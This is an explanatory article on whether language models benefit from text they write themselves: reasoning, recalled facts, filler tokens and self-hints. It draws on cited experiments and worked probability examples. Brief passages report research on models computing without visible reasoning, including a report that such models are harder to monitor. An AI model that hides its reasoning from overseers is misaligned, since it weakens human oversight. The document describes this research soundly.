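# Can a Language Model Trust the Context It Writes for Itself? Self-Generated Hints, Self-Consistency and Circular Reasoning

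## What it means for a model to write its own context

Self-generated context is text that a language model writes and then uses as input for its later output. Examples include the reasoning a chatbot writes before answering a maths question, the facts it lists before naming a king, the plan it drafts before writing code, and its earlier replies in the same conversation. Such text often improves the final answer, but it can also make the answer worse, because any mistake in the text becomes part of the model's input, usually before anyone has looked at it.

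A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). The system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the network again on the longer text. Lanchantin, Toshniwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Reason and Memorize with Self-Notes*, write this loop as

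x(t+1) = M(x(1), ..., x(t))

where M is the model and the x's are tokens. The general name for it is conditioning: each next piece of text comes from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far.

The formula has no term for who wrote the earlier tokens. The user's question, a web page and the model's own half-finished sentence all go in as tokens from one vocabulary. Chat systems add markers that separate the user's turns from the model's, and a model can learn to treat the two differently. But the markers are tokens too, and the text between them is input whoever wrote it. If a model writes "the box is at the park", that sentence changes the probabilities of every token after it, whether or not the box is there.

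Writing things down is useful to a model because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token, and a problem with several dependent steps may not fit into the one step that produces the answer. In an example from Lanchantin and colleagues, a model that reads "Alice has the box" and "Alice is at the park" can write that the box is at the park. When the story later puts a key in the box, the model needs only one more inference to locate the key. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on similar stories with questions that needed one or two inferences, then tested it on questions that needed four. It got 37.4% right when it answered directly, 94.2% when it wrote out reasoning after the question, and 97.8% when it took notes while reading the story.

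The loop also runs across the turns of a conversation. Anthropic's *Understanding the context window* describes each reply as text that "becomes part of a future input". According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, a guide that covers GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, earlier inputs and outputs carry over from step to step, but the system discards the reasoning. A later turn can therefore contain a model's conclusion without the reasoning that led to it.

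### Kinds of self-generated context

A rationale is a set of written reasoning steps that comes with an answer. Researchers also call it a chain of thought when it comes before the answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tried prompts that put the reasoning after the answer, and the models did about as well as they did with no reasoning. This is expected, since a model cannot condition its answer on text that does not exist yet. *Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) shows the dependence clearly by splitting the work into two model calls. The first asks for the reasoning and forbids a final answer. The second supplies the question and that reasoning, and asks for a short answer.

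Recalled facts are statements about the topic that need not form a step-by-step argument. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) gives the example of asking where the band Oasis played its first show. A model that answers immediately might give the same wrong answer eight times out of eight. If it first writes that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a famous music club there, it has a better chance of giving the right answer, the Boardwalk.

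A hint is a short cue about how to solve one particular question, such as "count the days in February first", that does not state the answer. A worked example is a similar problem with its solution, which the model makes up before it turns to the real one. What the model saw before writing matters especially for hints. In *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), the prompt for writing a hint contains the earlier wrong reasoning and the correct answer, so some of the information in the hint comes from the answer key even though a model wrote it.

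Plans and instruction files are written before the work starts. A plan outlines the steps of one task. In *Think First, Diffuse Fast* (2026), plans had a default limit of 100 tokens, and the planner never saw the correct answer. The default planner was Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing for a different model, so most of those plans were not self-generated in the sense used here. The exception was a set-up in which LLaDA, a model that fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of writing from left to right, wrote its own plan in one pass and answered in another. An instruction file lasts longer than a plan. An agent (a model that carries out long tasks with software tools) writes down rules or lessons, and later sessions load the file. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) describes a growing set of memory tools that keep bug fixes and project-wide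 constraints in such files. A wrong line in one of these files can spoil every task that loads it, not just a single answer as in a rationale.

A model's past replies in a chat influence its later answers, even though the model did not write them for that purpose. Chat systems usually feed the whole transcript back to the model, although Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of user turns in real multi-turn chats are largely self-contained. *What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of old replies using conversations in which a user revealed a task bit by bit. It replaced every earlier reply with the word "Acknowledged" and had the same model write its last answer again. The models were GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. Among 1,924 conversations with a clear right-or-wrong outcome, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures into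 successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores rose by 0.223 on tasks that asked for correct function calls and fell by 0.133 on coding tasks, perhaps because the replaced replies held drafts that the final program needed. Some of these changes are probably due to chance. When Li and colleagues reran 60 smaller edits, each to a single reply, under identical settings, only 43 gave the same kind of result all three times.

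### A short history

Prompts that ask for relevant knowledge first are slightly older than chain-of-thought prompting. In October 2021, Liu, Liu and colleagues, in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, had GPT-3 write up to twenty statements about a question and gave them to the model answering it. The answering model was usually a different one, but GPT-3 also gained 9.0% from its own statements.

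Chain-of-thought prompting followed in January 2022. Wei and colleagues put eight solved problems with written-out reasoning into the prompt, and the model imitated their format. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the largest GPT and PaLM models more than doubled their scores. Models well below 100 billion parameters did not improve, and the smaller ones wrote fluent but illogical steps.

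Later that year, *Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) combined the two ideas by having one model recite a passage from memory and then answer from it. Its motivating example is the tenth decimal digit of π. Hardly any text states that digit outright, but many list the digits in order, so a model that recites them can read off the answer.

Reasoning models are trained to write a rationale before answering, so users no longer have to ask for one. OpenAI released the first of its o1 models in September 2024. A thread on its developer forum, *How does multi-turn conversation work in the o1-preview Chat Completion API?*, quotes documentation from the time, which describes how these models "introduce reasoning tokens" and produce them before the visible answer.

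### One draw from a long sum

Call the question x, the self-written text z and the answer y. The probability that a model ends up at y is then

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(z | x) · P(y | x, z)

The chance of y is the sum, over every text z that the model might write, of the chance that it writes z multiplied by the chance that z leads to y. *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (Phan, Hoffman and colleagues, 2023) gave chain-of-thought methods this form. It treats the rationale as a latent variable, which affects the result but is missing from the data, since most training sets hold only questions and answers.

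The law of total probability guarantees that averaging over z gives back the original P(y | x) only within a single consistent distribution. A model that answers at once and a model that writes first follow different procedures, and nothing in training forces them to agree, so averaging over z can change the probability of y. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) explicitly distinguishes the sum over thinking texts from the probability of y with no thinking. According to *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models* (2023), writing z first can help when the direct answer is harder to model than each of the two steps, writing z and then getting from z to y.

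Nobody can compute the full sum because there are far too many possible texts. In practice, a system usually draws one z and answers from that (the common alternative is to draw several and take a vote), so the answer depends on which z it happens to draw. Sun and colleagues saw in their own method that if the model recites the wrong facts, the answering step can't detect the error and tends to give a wrong answer.

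Some invented numbers show how the luck adds up. Suppose a model gets 60% of a set of questions right when it answers directly. Now it writes a hint first. It writes a good hint 70% of the time, and a good hint leads to a right answer 90% of the time. Otherwise it writes a bad hint, which leads to a right answer only 20% of the time. Its accuracy is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69

So hints raise average accuracy by nine points, to 69%. Once the hint is written, though, the answer has a 90% chance of being right if the hint is good and a 20% chance if it is bad. Bad hints occur in less than a third of runs but account for 24 of the 31 points of error, or about three quarters of the mistakes.

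How often must the hints be good for the habit to pay? Write g for the share of good hints and set the two accuracies equal:

0.9g + 0.2(1 − g) = 0.6, so g = 4/7, or about 57%

The threshold lies above one half because a bad hint lowers accuracy by 40 points and a good one raises it by only 30. More generally, if direct answers are right with probability d, answers after a good hint with probability a, and answers after a bad hint with probability b, the break-even share of good hints is (d − b)/(a − b). It falls to zero when a bad hint does no harm. If something could flag the bad hints, and the model discarded them and answered those questions directly, accuracy would be 0.63 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.81. The twelve-point gain would come entirely from telling good hints from bad.

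That last calculation assumes that bad hints occur on questions of ordinary difficulty, but with real questions they probably don't. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest real counterpart. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered two sets of 1,000 factual questions, 100 times each, and a second call with web search checked every fact the model recalled before answering. The table shows the share of correct answers.

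| Question set | All recalled facts true | At least one false | Reasoning switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | 71.1% | 32.2% | 45.7% |
| SimpleQA-Verified | 41.4% | 26.4% | 20.6% |

The EntityQuestions results look like the hint example, with accuracy above the baseline when the facts were true and below it when they were false. On SimpleQA-Verified, even reasoning that contained a false fact did better than no reasoning. The comparison is rough because the first two columns leave out runs with no checkable facts. A more serious problem is that hard questions produce both false facts and wrong answers, so part of the gap is due only to difficulty. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared runs on the same question. Runs with a false fact still did worse, but the effect looks much smaller, with fitted lines that have slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no effect.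 Some of the remaining effect may be noise, since a rate could be based on as few as ten runs.

### Three questions about trust

Asking whether a model can trust its own text means asking whether the text is true, whether it improves the answer, and whether it makes the model's confidence a more reliable sign that the answer is right.

True statements are usually more useful to a model than false ones, but exceptions are easy to find. Liu and colleagues had experts label statements that had changed an answering model's result from wrong to right or the reverse. The experts judged 83% of them factual, 72% helpful and 13% harmful. But without knowing the statements' effects, they also labelled as helpful 21% of those that had turned a right answer into a wrong one. False statements can also help. GPT-3 wrote that "A tripod is a kind of easel", which is false as written, but it helped the answering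 model choose the correct number of legs. Wei and colleagues read 50 correct solutions by LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, and found that two had reached the right number through faulty reasoning.

Better answers and better confidence can part ways as well. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Rationales Are Not Silver Bullets*, trained the model LLaMA-2-7B on 18 tasks, once with answers alone and once with rationales added. The rationales lowered accuracy on 11 tasks and improved calibration, the match between confidence and how often the answers are right, on 12. Since there were only 18 tasks, at least five of them must have seen both. (GPT-3.5 wrote the rationales for the training, so this is not a pure case of a model reading its own words.)

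The opposite can happen too, as the invented hints show. Suppose the model used to report 60% confidence in its direct answers, and 60% of them were correct. Now it reports 90% after every hint, because a bad hint reads as smoothly as a good one. Its accuracy has risen nine points to 69%, but it now overstates that accuracy by 21 points.

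## How a model can gain from its own words when no new information comes in

When a model writes itself a hint or a list of facts, it looks nothing up. Everything in the text comes from the question and from the model's weights, the numbers that hold whatever the model learned in training. A short argument seems to show that such text can't improve an answer:

1. The model computes the text from the question, its weights and a random draw, which picks among the likely tokens.
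2. The random draw has no connection with the truth. The dice fall the same way whichever answer is right.
3. So a reader who already has the question and the weights learns nothing about the right answer from the text.
4. An ideal reasoner changes its answer only when it learns something.
5. So the text is no help to an ideal reasoner that has the question and the weights.

Call the question X, the weights W, the random draw R, the text Z and the right answer Y. Then Z = f(X, W, R), and R is independent of Y given X and W. It follows that

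P(Y | X, W, Z) = P(Y | X, W)

This is a case of the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory. The result of processing data can't hold more information about anything else than the data did.

The argument is sound as long as no outside information enters. It fails if a hint was written with the answer key in view or if the reasoning includes search results. It also applies only to a reader who has the weights. Someone who asks a chatbot about Oasis doesn't have them, and can learn a lot from a list of recalled facts because the list shows some of what the weights hold. The model itself runs on its weights but has no way to search them.

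A model's own text can help it even when the text adds no new information, because the model is not an ideal reasoner. An ideal reasoner immediately knows every consequence of the information it has, so given 4,817 and 3,962, it also knows their product. A model may need to write out intermediate steps, as a schoolchild writes down partial products. The argument does rule out counting the text as independent evidence for the answer, a mistake related to what researchers call self-delusion.

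### What a limited reader can compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits the depth of the computation behind any one token, however hard the question is. Complexity theorists describe the limit with a class called TC0, the problems that circuits of constant depth and reasonable size can solve. According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer without written steps inside TC0.

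Tracking five cups through a long list of swaps means composing permutations of five objects. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) describes this problem as widely conjectured to lie outside TC0. If the conjecture is true, a transformer that has to answer immediately will fail on long enough lists, however it was trained. If the transformer can instead write down the order of the cups after every swap, each step is easy because it depends only on the previous line and one swap.

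The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many steps it writes. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the transformer gains little and stays in a class close to TC0. If the number grows in proportion to the length, the transformer can recognise all regular languages, a family of problems that includes the cups. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems in the class P, according to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026). These are the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, the usual formal stand-in for "feasible". With no limit on the steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program. The proofs typically use the written tokens as the machine's memory. The transformer reads the current state from its own text, carries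 out one step and writes the next state.

These theorems show what some transformer could do with the right weights, but not that training finds those weights, a caveat stated in the 2023 paper. They also don't establish when a real model has to start writing, and that point is moving. According to a Chinese press report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved, with no written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for earlier models. The tests were done for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published by Britain's AI Security Institute.

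Information theory has a matching notion for limited readers. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) starts from a family V of the predictions that a reader is able to make. The reader's remaining uncertainty about Y after seeing X is the lowest average surprise that any predictor f in the family can reach:

H_V(Y | X) = min over f in V of the average of −log₂ f(Y | X)

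Usable information is the drop in that uncertainty when the reader gets to see X:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

If V contains every possible predictor, this is ordinary Shannon information. For a weaker reader it can be much less.

Suppose a reader must decide whether the number of heads in four coin flips is even, but can combine only two symbols at a time. The four flips together determine the answer, but any two of them leave it at fifty-fifty, so the reader has zero usable information. If the reader can take notes, it can write "odd" or "even" for the first two flips, combine that note with the third flip, and combine the new note with the fourth. The last note gives it the answer, one full bit, without any new information from outside. The notes don't have to be reliable to help. If each of the three steps independently goes wrong one time in ten, the last note is still right 75.6%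 of the time, including the cases where two errors cancel out.

The 2020 paper gives a similar example, in which decrypting an intercepted message creates usable information, and presents this as invalidating the data processing inequality. *Data Checklist* (2024) maintains that nothing violates the inequality, since processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about wording, because the inequality is a theorem about Shannon information, and usable information doesn't obey it.

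Self-written text can bring a model closer to what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the same question and weights, but it can't reliably take the model past that point.

### Testing the idea on questions with nothing to work out

Writing down intermediate results helps with the cups and the coins because those problems need them. The benefit is harder to explain for factual questions such as "Who is the author of this book?", which have no steps. The model's weights either hold the name or they don't, so it isn't obvious what reasoning could add.

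Gekhman and colleagues tested this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B. Users can switch these models' reasoning on or off, which changes what the model writes but not its weights. The study used two question sets. EntityQuestions consists of one-step questions built from templates, and 903 of the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA-Verified need only one step.

Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is right. If a model answers a question n times and gets it right c times, the estimate is

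pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. Suppose 2 answers in 100 are right. Then pass@1, which is ordinary accuracy, is 2%, but pass@50 is about 75%. A high pass@k therefore shows that the right answer is within the model's reach, even if the model rarely gives it. It doesn't show that a user would get that answer, since someone would still have to pick it out from the wrong ones.

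Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets, up to the maximum of 100 samples. The gap often widened as k grew, and for Qwen3-32B on SimpleQA-Verified, reasoning nearly doubled the score at some values of k. So with reasoning, the models reached answers that had almost never come up without it, as well as giving likely answers more often.

The gains from reasoning don't seem to come only from more varied guesses, which would make at least one right answer in a hundred attempts more likely. Gekhman and colleagues chose EntityQuestions templates with very many possible answers, such as a person's spouse or a book's author, where lucky guesses are rarely right. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, which reports separate experiments on 13 models, also found that models trained to reason answered the same question correctly in a larger share of attempts when reasoning was on,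 whereas more varied guessing would have made them less consistent.

Breaking questions into parts doesn't explain the gain either. Reasoning helped no more on SimpleQA-Verified questions labelled as multi-step or requiring reasoning than on simple ones, though few questions had these labels and the error bars were wide.

### Filler text as extra computation

To separate the effect of extra computation from the effect of the reasoning's content, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the reasoning Gemini 2.5 Flash had written with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, and had the model answer from that. Compared with turning reasoning off, the filler raised accuracy on single answers by 5.6 percentage points on SimpleQA-Verified, to 26.2%, and by 9.7 points on EntityQuestions, to 55.4%.

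Part of this gain could come from switching to reasoning mode, if training made the model generally better in that mode. To check, they also tried reasoning mode with a single "Let me think." The long version, which differed only in length, did consistently better. On SimpleQA-Verified, though, the benefit grew only up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

Filler delivered about three quarters of the accuracy gain from real reasoning on SimpleQA-Verified and nearly nine tenths on EntityQuestions. This comparison is rough, because the accuracies for real reasoning, 27.9% and 56.9%, come from slightly smaller versions of the two question sets, which leave out 25 and 39 questions that were probably hard. On pass@k, filler of any length fell short of real reasoning. The content of the reasoning seems to matter most for answers that are hard to reach, and much less for the average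 single answer.

*Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) recounts that in 2023 Lanham and colleagues replaced written reasoning with rows of dots and saw no benefit. A year later, Pfau and colleagues got small transformers to use such filler, but only after special training. Models from around 2025 could use it without that training. With 300 counting tokens before the answer, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on questions that chain three facts together rose from 18% to 34%.

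Brauer and colleagues looked inside two open models to see what happens at the filler dots. With filler, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% on questions such as "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?" and from 31% to 61% on small systems of equations. They then used the logit lens, which translates a model's internal state at each layer into the closest token. On questions that add two facts, the first fact appeared early in the row of dots, the second later, and the sum just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both facts were usually still there but the sum was missing.

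They also transplanted the internal states at the dots from one question to another that had the same number to add. With 100 dots, the model then gave the answer to the question the states came from outright 13% of the time. So the states at the dots affect the answer, although a transplant usually isn't enough to replace it.

Filler does less than written steps. When a model writes "the cups are now in the order 3, 1, 2, 5, 4", that result goes back in at the first layer and the next step can start from it. A row of dots sends no result back. It lets the model do more work in parallel but not more steps in sequence, so the suggestion by Gekhman and colleagues that extra tokens get round the depth limit of a single pass can't be quite right for fixed filler. The logit lens results fit this. With filler, the intermediate values formed in the same order of layers as without it, but were spread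 over more positions. With written steps, each value formed just before the model wrote it. The extra positions can still help in theory, and *Thinking Without Words* (2026) lists several papers that suggest filler widens what a transformer can express.

In most of these tests, the experimenters inserted the filler, but Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, could also write its own. When told not to reason in words, it produced the requested filler in 71% of attempts. On those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

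The effect varies a lot between models. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 models with the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, after ten worked examples in the same format. The table shows accuracy for six of them.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
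| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% | 26.2% | 33.2% | 30.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 98.5% | 100.0% |

GPT-5.5 had almost no room to improve. With both GPT models, the experimenters couldn't insert the filler into the reply themselves, which may have skewed the results.

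In one of their tests, Qwen3-235B's filler positions could not read anything that came before them, including the question, yet filler still improved multiplication. The model can't have been working on the problem at those positions, so a gain from filler doesn't prove hidden work on the question. The filler may have changed where the model directs its attention, or shifted the positions of the other tokens. Lists of animals or fruits, which should have been neutral filler, made Qwen3.5-397B abandon the answer format, and its multiplication accuracy fell to nearly zero. The evidence for hidden work is better in the models that Brauer and colleagues examined internally, where they could read the intermediate values. Nobody has published a similar analysis of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

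### Recalling related facts

The content of the reasoning also matters, and Gekhman and colleagues tested it separately. On factual questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning contained few logical steps. The model mostly listed candidate answers, planned searches it couldn't run, and recalled facts on the topic.

They had a model extract the facts and delete any that merely repeated the question. Another pass deleted statements that gave away either the correct answer or the one the model had chosen. They then gave the remaining facts back to Gemini 2.5 Flash, both as ordinary context with reasoning off and in place of the reasoning with reasoning on. Each version had a control with meaningless text of the same length, so extra computation couldn't explain a difference. In both versions, the model did clearly better with the facts than with the meaningless text. On EntityQuestions, it did as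 well with the short list in place of the reasoning as it did with the full reasoning.

One question was "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" With reasoning off, the model wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings in order and correctly answered Birendra Bir Bikram Shah Dev. The experimenters then removed the statement that Birendra was the tenth king, switched reasoning off and gave the model the rest of the list. It answered correctly again. When they gave it filler of the same length instead of the list, it named the seventh king.

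The model already had the nine earlier kings in its weights, so an ideal reasoner would gain nothing from seeing them. But the model can probably continue a list more easily than it can jump to the tenth entry, much as it can produce a digit of π more easily after reciting the digits before it. Gekhman and colleagues call this factual priming, after the psychological finding that thinking of one concept makes related ones easier to retrieve.

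The filter removed only statements that tied the answer to the question, so the answer could still leak through elsewhere in the list, and a name that appears twice is a strong clue. Gekhman and colleagues therefore tried a stricter filter that deleted every fact mentioning the answer. Performance dropped but stayed well above the level with filler. Leakage may not explain the whole drop, because the stricter filter also removed useful facts. A leak from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the stronger model that extracted the facts, is harder to rule out. It was instructed to add nothing, but it may have corrected some that were muddled.

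If self-written text works by helping a model recall facts already stored in its weights, it should help with those facts and do little for missing ones. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested this on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The title refers to facts the model hasn't stored (empty shelves) and facts it has stored but can't recall (lost keys).

A fact counted as stored ("encoded") if the model could produce it in its original setting. With reasoning off, the model saw the Wikipedia passage up to the point where the answer came, then either completed the sentence or answered a question about the fact. More than half of the gradable responses had to be right in at least one of these two tasks. To count as known, a fact needed a majority of right answers on each of four questions. Two followed the direction of the original text (such as where Oasis played its first show), and two reversed it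 (such as which band played its first show at the Boardwalk).

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them. In models trained to reason, switching reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not known, but only 5–20% of those that were not encoded (a figure caption gives 5–15%).

Reasoning helped most where recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20.1 percentage points on facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 11.3 on facts from popular ones. For GPT-5, it added 19 points on reverse questions and 12 on direct ones. When the questions were multiple-choice, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones for any of the 13 models, so the models evidently had the link between the two names in their weights but had trouble recalling it.

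This fits the ceiling on self-written text well, but partly because of how "encoded" is defined. A typical test passage gives the model about a hundred words of related facts from Wikipedia before asking for the answer, which is itself a form of factual priming. The facts a model recalls after reading such a passage are the ones its own priming should be able to reach, so a large difference between the two groups was to be expected. Facts that failed the test are also likely to be more obscure, with fewer related facts for the model to recall. The small share of them that the model still recovered might be educated guesses, or encoded facts that the test missed.

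### When the recalled facts are false

A list of kings helps only if the model gets most of them right. In the audit by Gekhman and colleagues, runs with a false fact reached the right answer much less often than runs whose facts were all true.

Some of the labels behind that gap may be wrong, because the verifier was told to mark a fact as incorrect if its web search found no evidence either way. An obscure but true fact could therefore count as false, and obscure facts probably come up more often on hard questions. The experimenters checked ten "correct" and ten "incorrect" labels by hand and agreed with all of them, but ten out of ten is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 26% for either kind of label.

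To remove the effect of difficulty, Gekhman and colleagues compared runs within the same question. For each question with at least ten runs of each kind, they plotted the accuracy of the runs with only true facts on the horizontal axis and the accuracy of the runs with a false fact on the vertical axis. The fitted lines have slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, which are below the diagonal's slope of 1, and they take this as a sign that false facts harm accuracy.

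But a slope below 1 is also what sampling noise produces. Suppose false facts have no effect at all, and each question has one true accuracy p for both kinds of run. The plotted accuracies come from a limited number of runs, so they miss p by some random amount. A question that lands far to the right on the plot is there partly by luck, and its accuracy on the vertical axis doesn't share that luck. So the points on the right tend to fall below the diagonal and the points on the left tend to lie above it, which flattens the line. Statisticians call this regression dilution, and for an ordinary fitted line the expected slope is

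slope = Var(p) / (Var(p) + noise)

where the noise is the average of p(1 − p)/n, and n is the number of runs behind each horizontal value. If the true accuracies are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Var(p) is 1/12 and the average of p(1 − p) is 1/6. With ten runs per question,

slope = 0.0833 / (0.0833 + 0.0167) = 0.83

That is slightly lower than both reported slopes, and it involves no effect from false facts. With 50 runs per question, the same calculation gives 0.96.

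So noise alone could lower the slope that much if most questions had only ten to twelve runs with all facts true. Ten was the minimum, and with 100 runs per question many must have had more, so noise probably explains only part of the shortfall. But if most accuracies lie near the middle of the range, even 20 runs can give a slope of 0.83. If the line had to pass through the origin, noise would lower the slope much less, and ten runs would give about 0.95.

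The average difference between the two accuracies across all questions would be a better measure than the slope. Luck raises each accuracy as often as it lowers it, so it cancels out in the average, while any real harm from false facts would remain.

Even if runs that recall a false fact were clearly wrong more often than other runs on the same question, that wouldn't quite prove that the false fact caused the wrong answers. A run that starts by confusing two people with the same name will recall false facts and then give a wrong answer, and the initial confusion may have caused both. To settle this, an experimenter would have to insert a false fact into a run that was going well and check whether the answer changes.

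Gekhman and colleagues also used the audit to estimate how much checking could help. From the 100 runs per question, they calculated how accurate a system would be if it could always pick a run of a certain kind.

| Runs kept | SimpleQA-Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.9% | 56.9% |
| Runs that recall facts | 30.2% | 58.4% |
| Runs that recall only true facts | 31.3% | 59.8% |

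The total gain is 3.4 points on SimpleQA-Verified and 2.9 on EntityQuestions. Keeping only the runs that recall facts, true or false, accounts for two thirds of the gain on SimpleQA-Verified and about half on EntityQuestions. The remaining 1.1 and 1.4 points, respectively, come from telling true facts from false ones.

The verifier in that last step searched the web, so its verdicts bring in new information and the argument at the start of this section doesn't apply to them. The figures also assume that a run with only true facts is always available, because the calculation dropped questions without such a run. A system that can search the web for every recalled fact could just as well search for the answer.

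## Hints, examples and feedback written for the question at hand

A model that recalls related facts does so before its first answer. It can also answer first, comment on the attempt and try again. Researchers call this self-hinting, and the basic procedure has three steps:

1. The model answers the question, usually with written reasoning.
2. It reads the question again, along with some record of the attempt, and writes a hint.
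3. It answers the question again with the hint in its input.

Versions differ mainly in what the model sees at step 2. It may see only its own attempt. If someone also supplies the correct answer, or tells the model that its attempt was wrong, that outside information may account for any gain.

### Earlier answers and plans as hints

The simplest record of an attempt is its answer. *Progressive-Hint Prompting Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that adds the model's first answer after the question, in the form "The answer is near to 6", and has the model solve the problem again, repeating this until two answers in a row agree. The prompt includes solved examples with both right and wrong hints, so that the model learns it may depart from them. These hints are candidate answers, so they aren't hints in the strict sense. With a prompt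 of long worked solutions, the method raised the accuracy of text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model, from 67.0% to 71.6% on GSM8K.

The same procedure did worse when it started from poorer first answers, which the model had produced without any reasoning. Over six sets of maths questions, average accuracy was 77.6% with no hints, 79.8% with hints from the good first answers and 73.8% with hints from the poor ones. Hints from the poor first answers still raised accuracy on the three sets where most of those answers were right, but lowered it on the three where most were wrong. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, 28% of the poor first answers were right, and accuracy fell from 48.8% without hints to 35.4% with them. The stopping rule probably adds to the harm, because two matching answers end the process, so it stops as soon as the model repeats a wrong hint.

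*Self-Hint Prompting Improves Zero-shot Reasoning in Large Language Models via Reflective Cycle* (Chen, Tian and Jin, 2024) gives the model back its plan instead of its answer. The model first writes a plan and solves the problem. It is then told to check the plan for errors of comprehension and reasoning, revise it and carry it out again. This repeats until two answers agree or five rounds have passed, and the model is never given the correct answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 8.3 points on AQuA over the same kind of plan without revision, but only about half a point on GSM8K and on SVAMP, another set of word problems. The main comparisons don't include a vote among several independent attempts, which would use about as much compute, so it's unclear how much of the gain comes from revising the plan rather than from making more attempts.

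### Writing a hint with the correct answer in view

*More Yap Less Meaning* made the second step much easier by supplying the answer. The experiment used eight models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Five were ordinary models from the Llama, Phi, Qwen and Gemma families, and three were reasoning models that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1. The models had to answer questions on algebra and school maths, solve logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, and judge whether sentences about sport were plausible.

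After each wrong answer, the model received its reasoning, its answer and the correct answer, and wrote a hint of one to three sentences. If the hint revealed the answer, the model had to write another, up to three times, after which the software masked the answer. The model then answered again with only the question and the hint. Average accuracy rose by 4.4 points, and the reasoning models gained no more than the others.

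Even that small gain overstates how much the hints helped, because only wrong answers got a second try. No right answer could become wrong, and some wrong answers would have been corrected by chance, since the models draw their answers partly at random. In a control, the experimenters replaced the hint with a message that the previous answer was wrong, and accuracy rose by 2.45 points. Much of this gain came from questions with few possible answers. On the sport questions, for example, telling a model that "plausible" is wrong reveals the answer. On the word problems with numerical answers, the control gained only 0.9 points on average. The control covered 31 of the 40 combinations of model and question set, so the difference between 4.4 and 2.45 is only a rough measure of what the hints added.

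Longer hints were associated with smaller gains. Many of the long ones repeated themselves, carried on with the problem or recited formatting rules. Hard questions might make a weak model both ramble and fail, so the experimenters also compared 100 examples of similar difficulty by hand and saw the same pattern. That comparison still doesn't separate the effect of length from the effect of rambling, which would require an experiment that shortens long hints. They also found that successful and unsuccessful hints had nearly the same keywords, such as "total cost" and "basketball player". This is weak evidence that the hints were alike, because keywords can't distinguish advice to add the costs from advice to subtract them.

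*More Yap Less Meaning* infers from these results that a model that fails to correct its mistake when it knows the right answer is unlikely to correct it when it doesn't. This would follow if the test differed from ordinary self-correction only in supplying the answer, but it also made the task harder. In ordinary self-correction, a model can look at its old solution and fix one line, for example by changing 7 × 8 = 54 to 56. Here it had to turn that discovery into neutral advice without stating the result, and then solve the whole problem again without seeing the old solution. A model could find its error and still fail at either of those steps.

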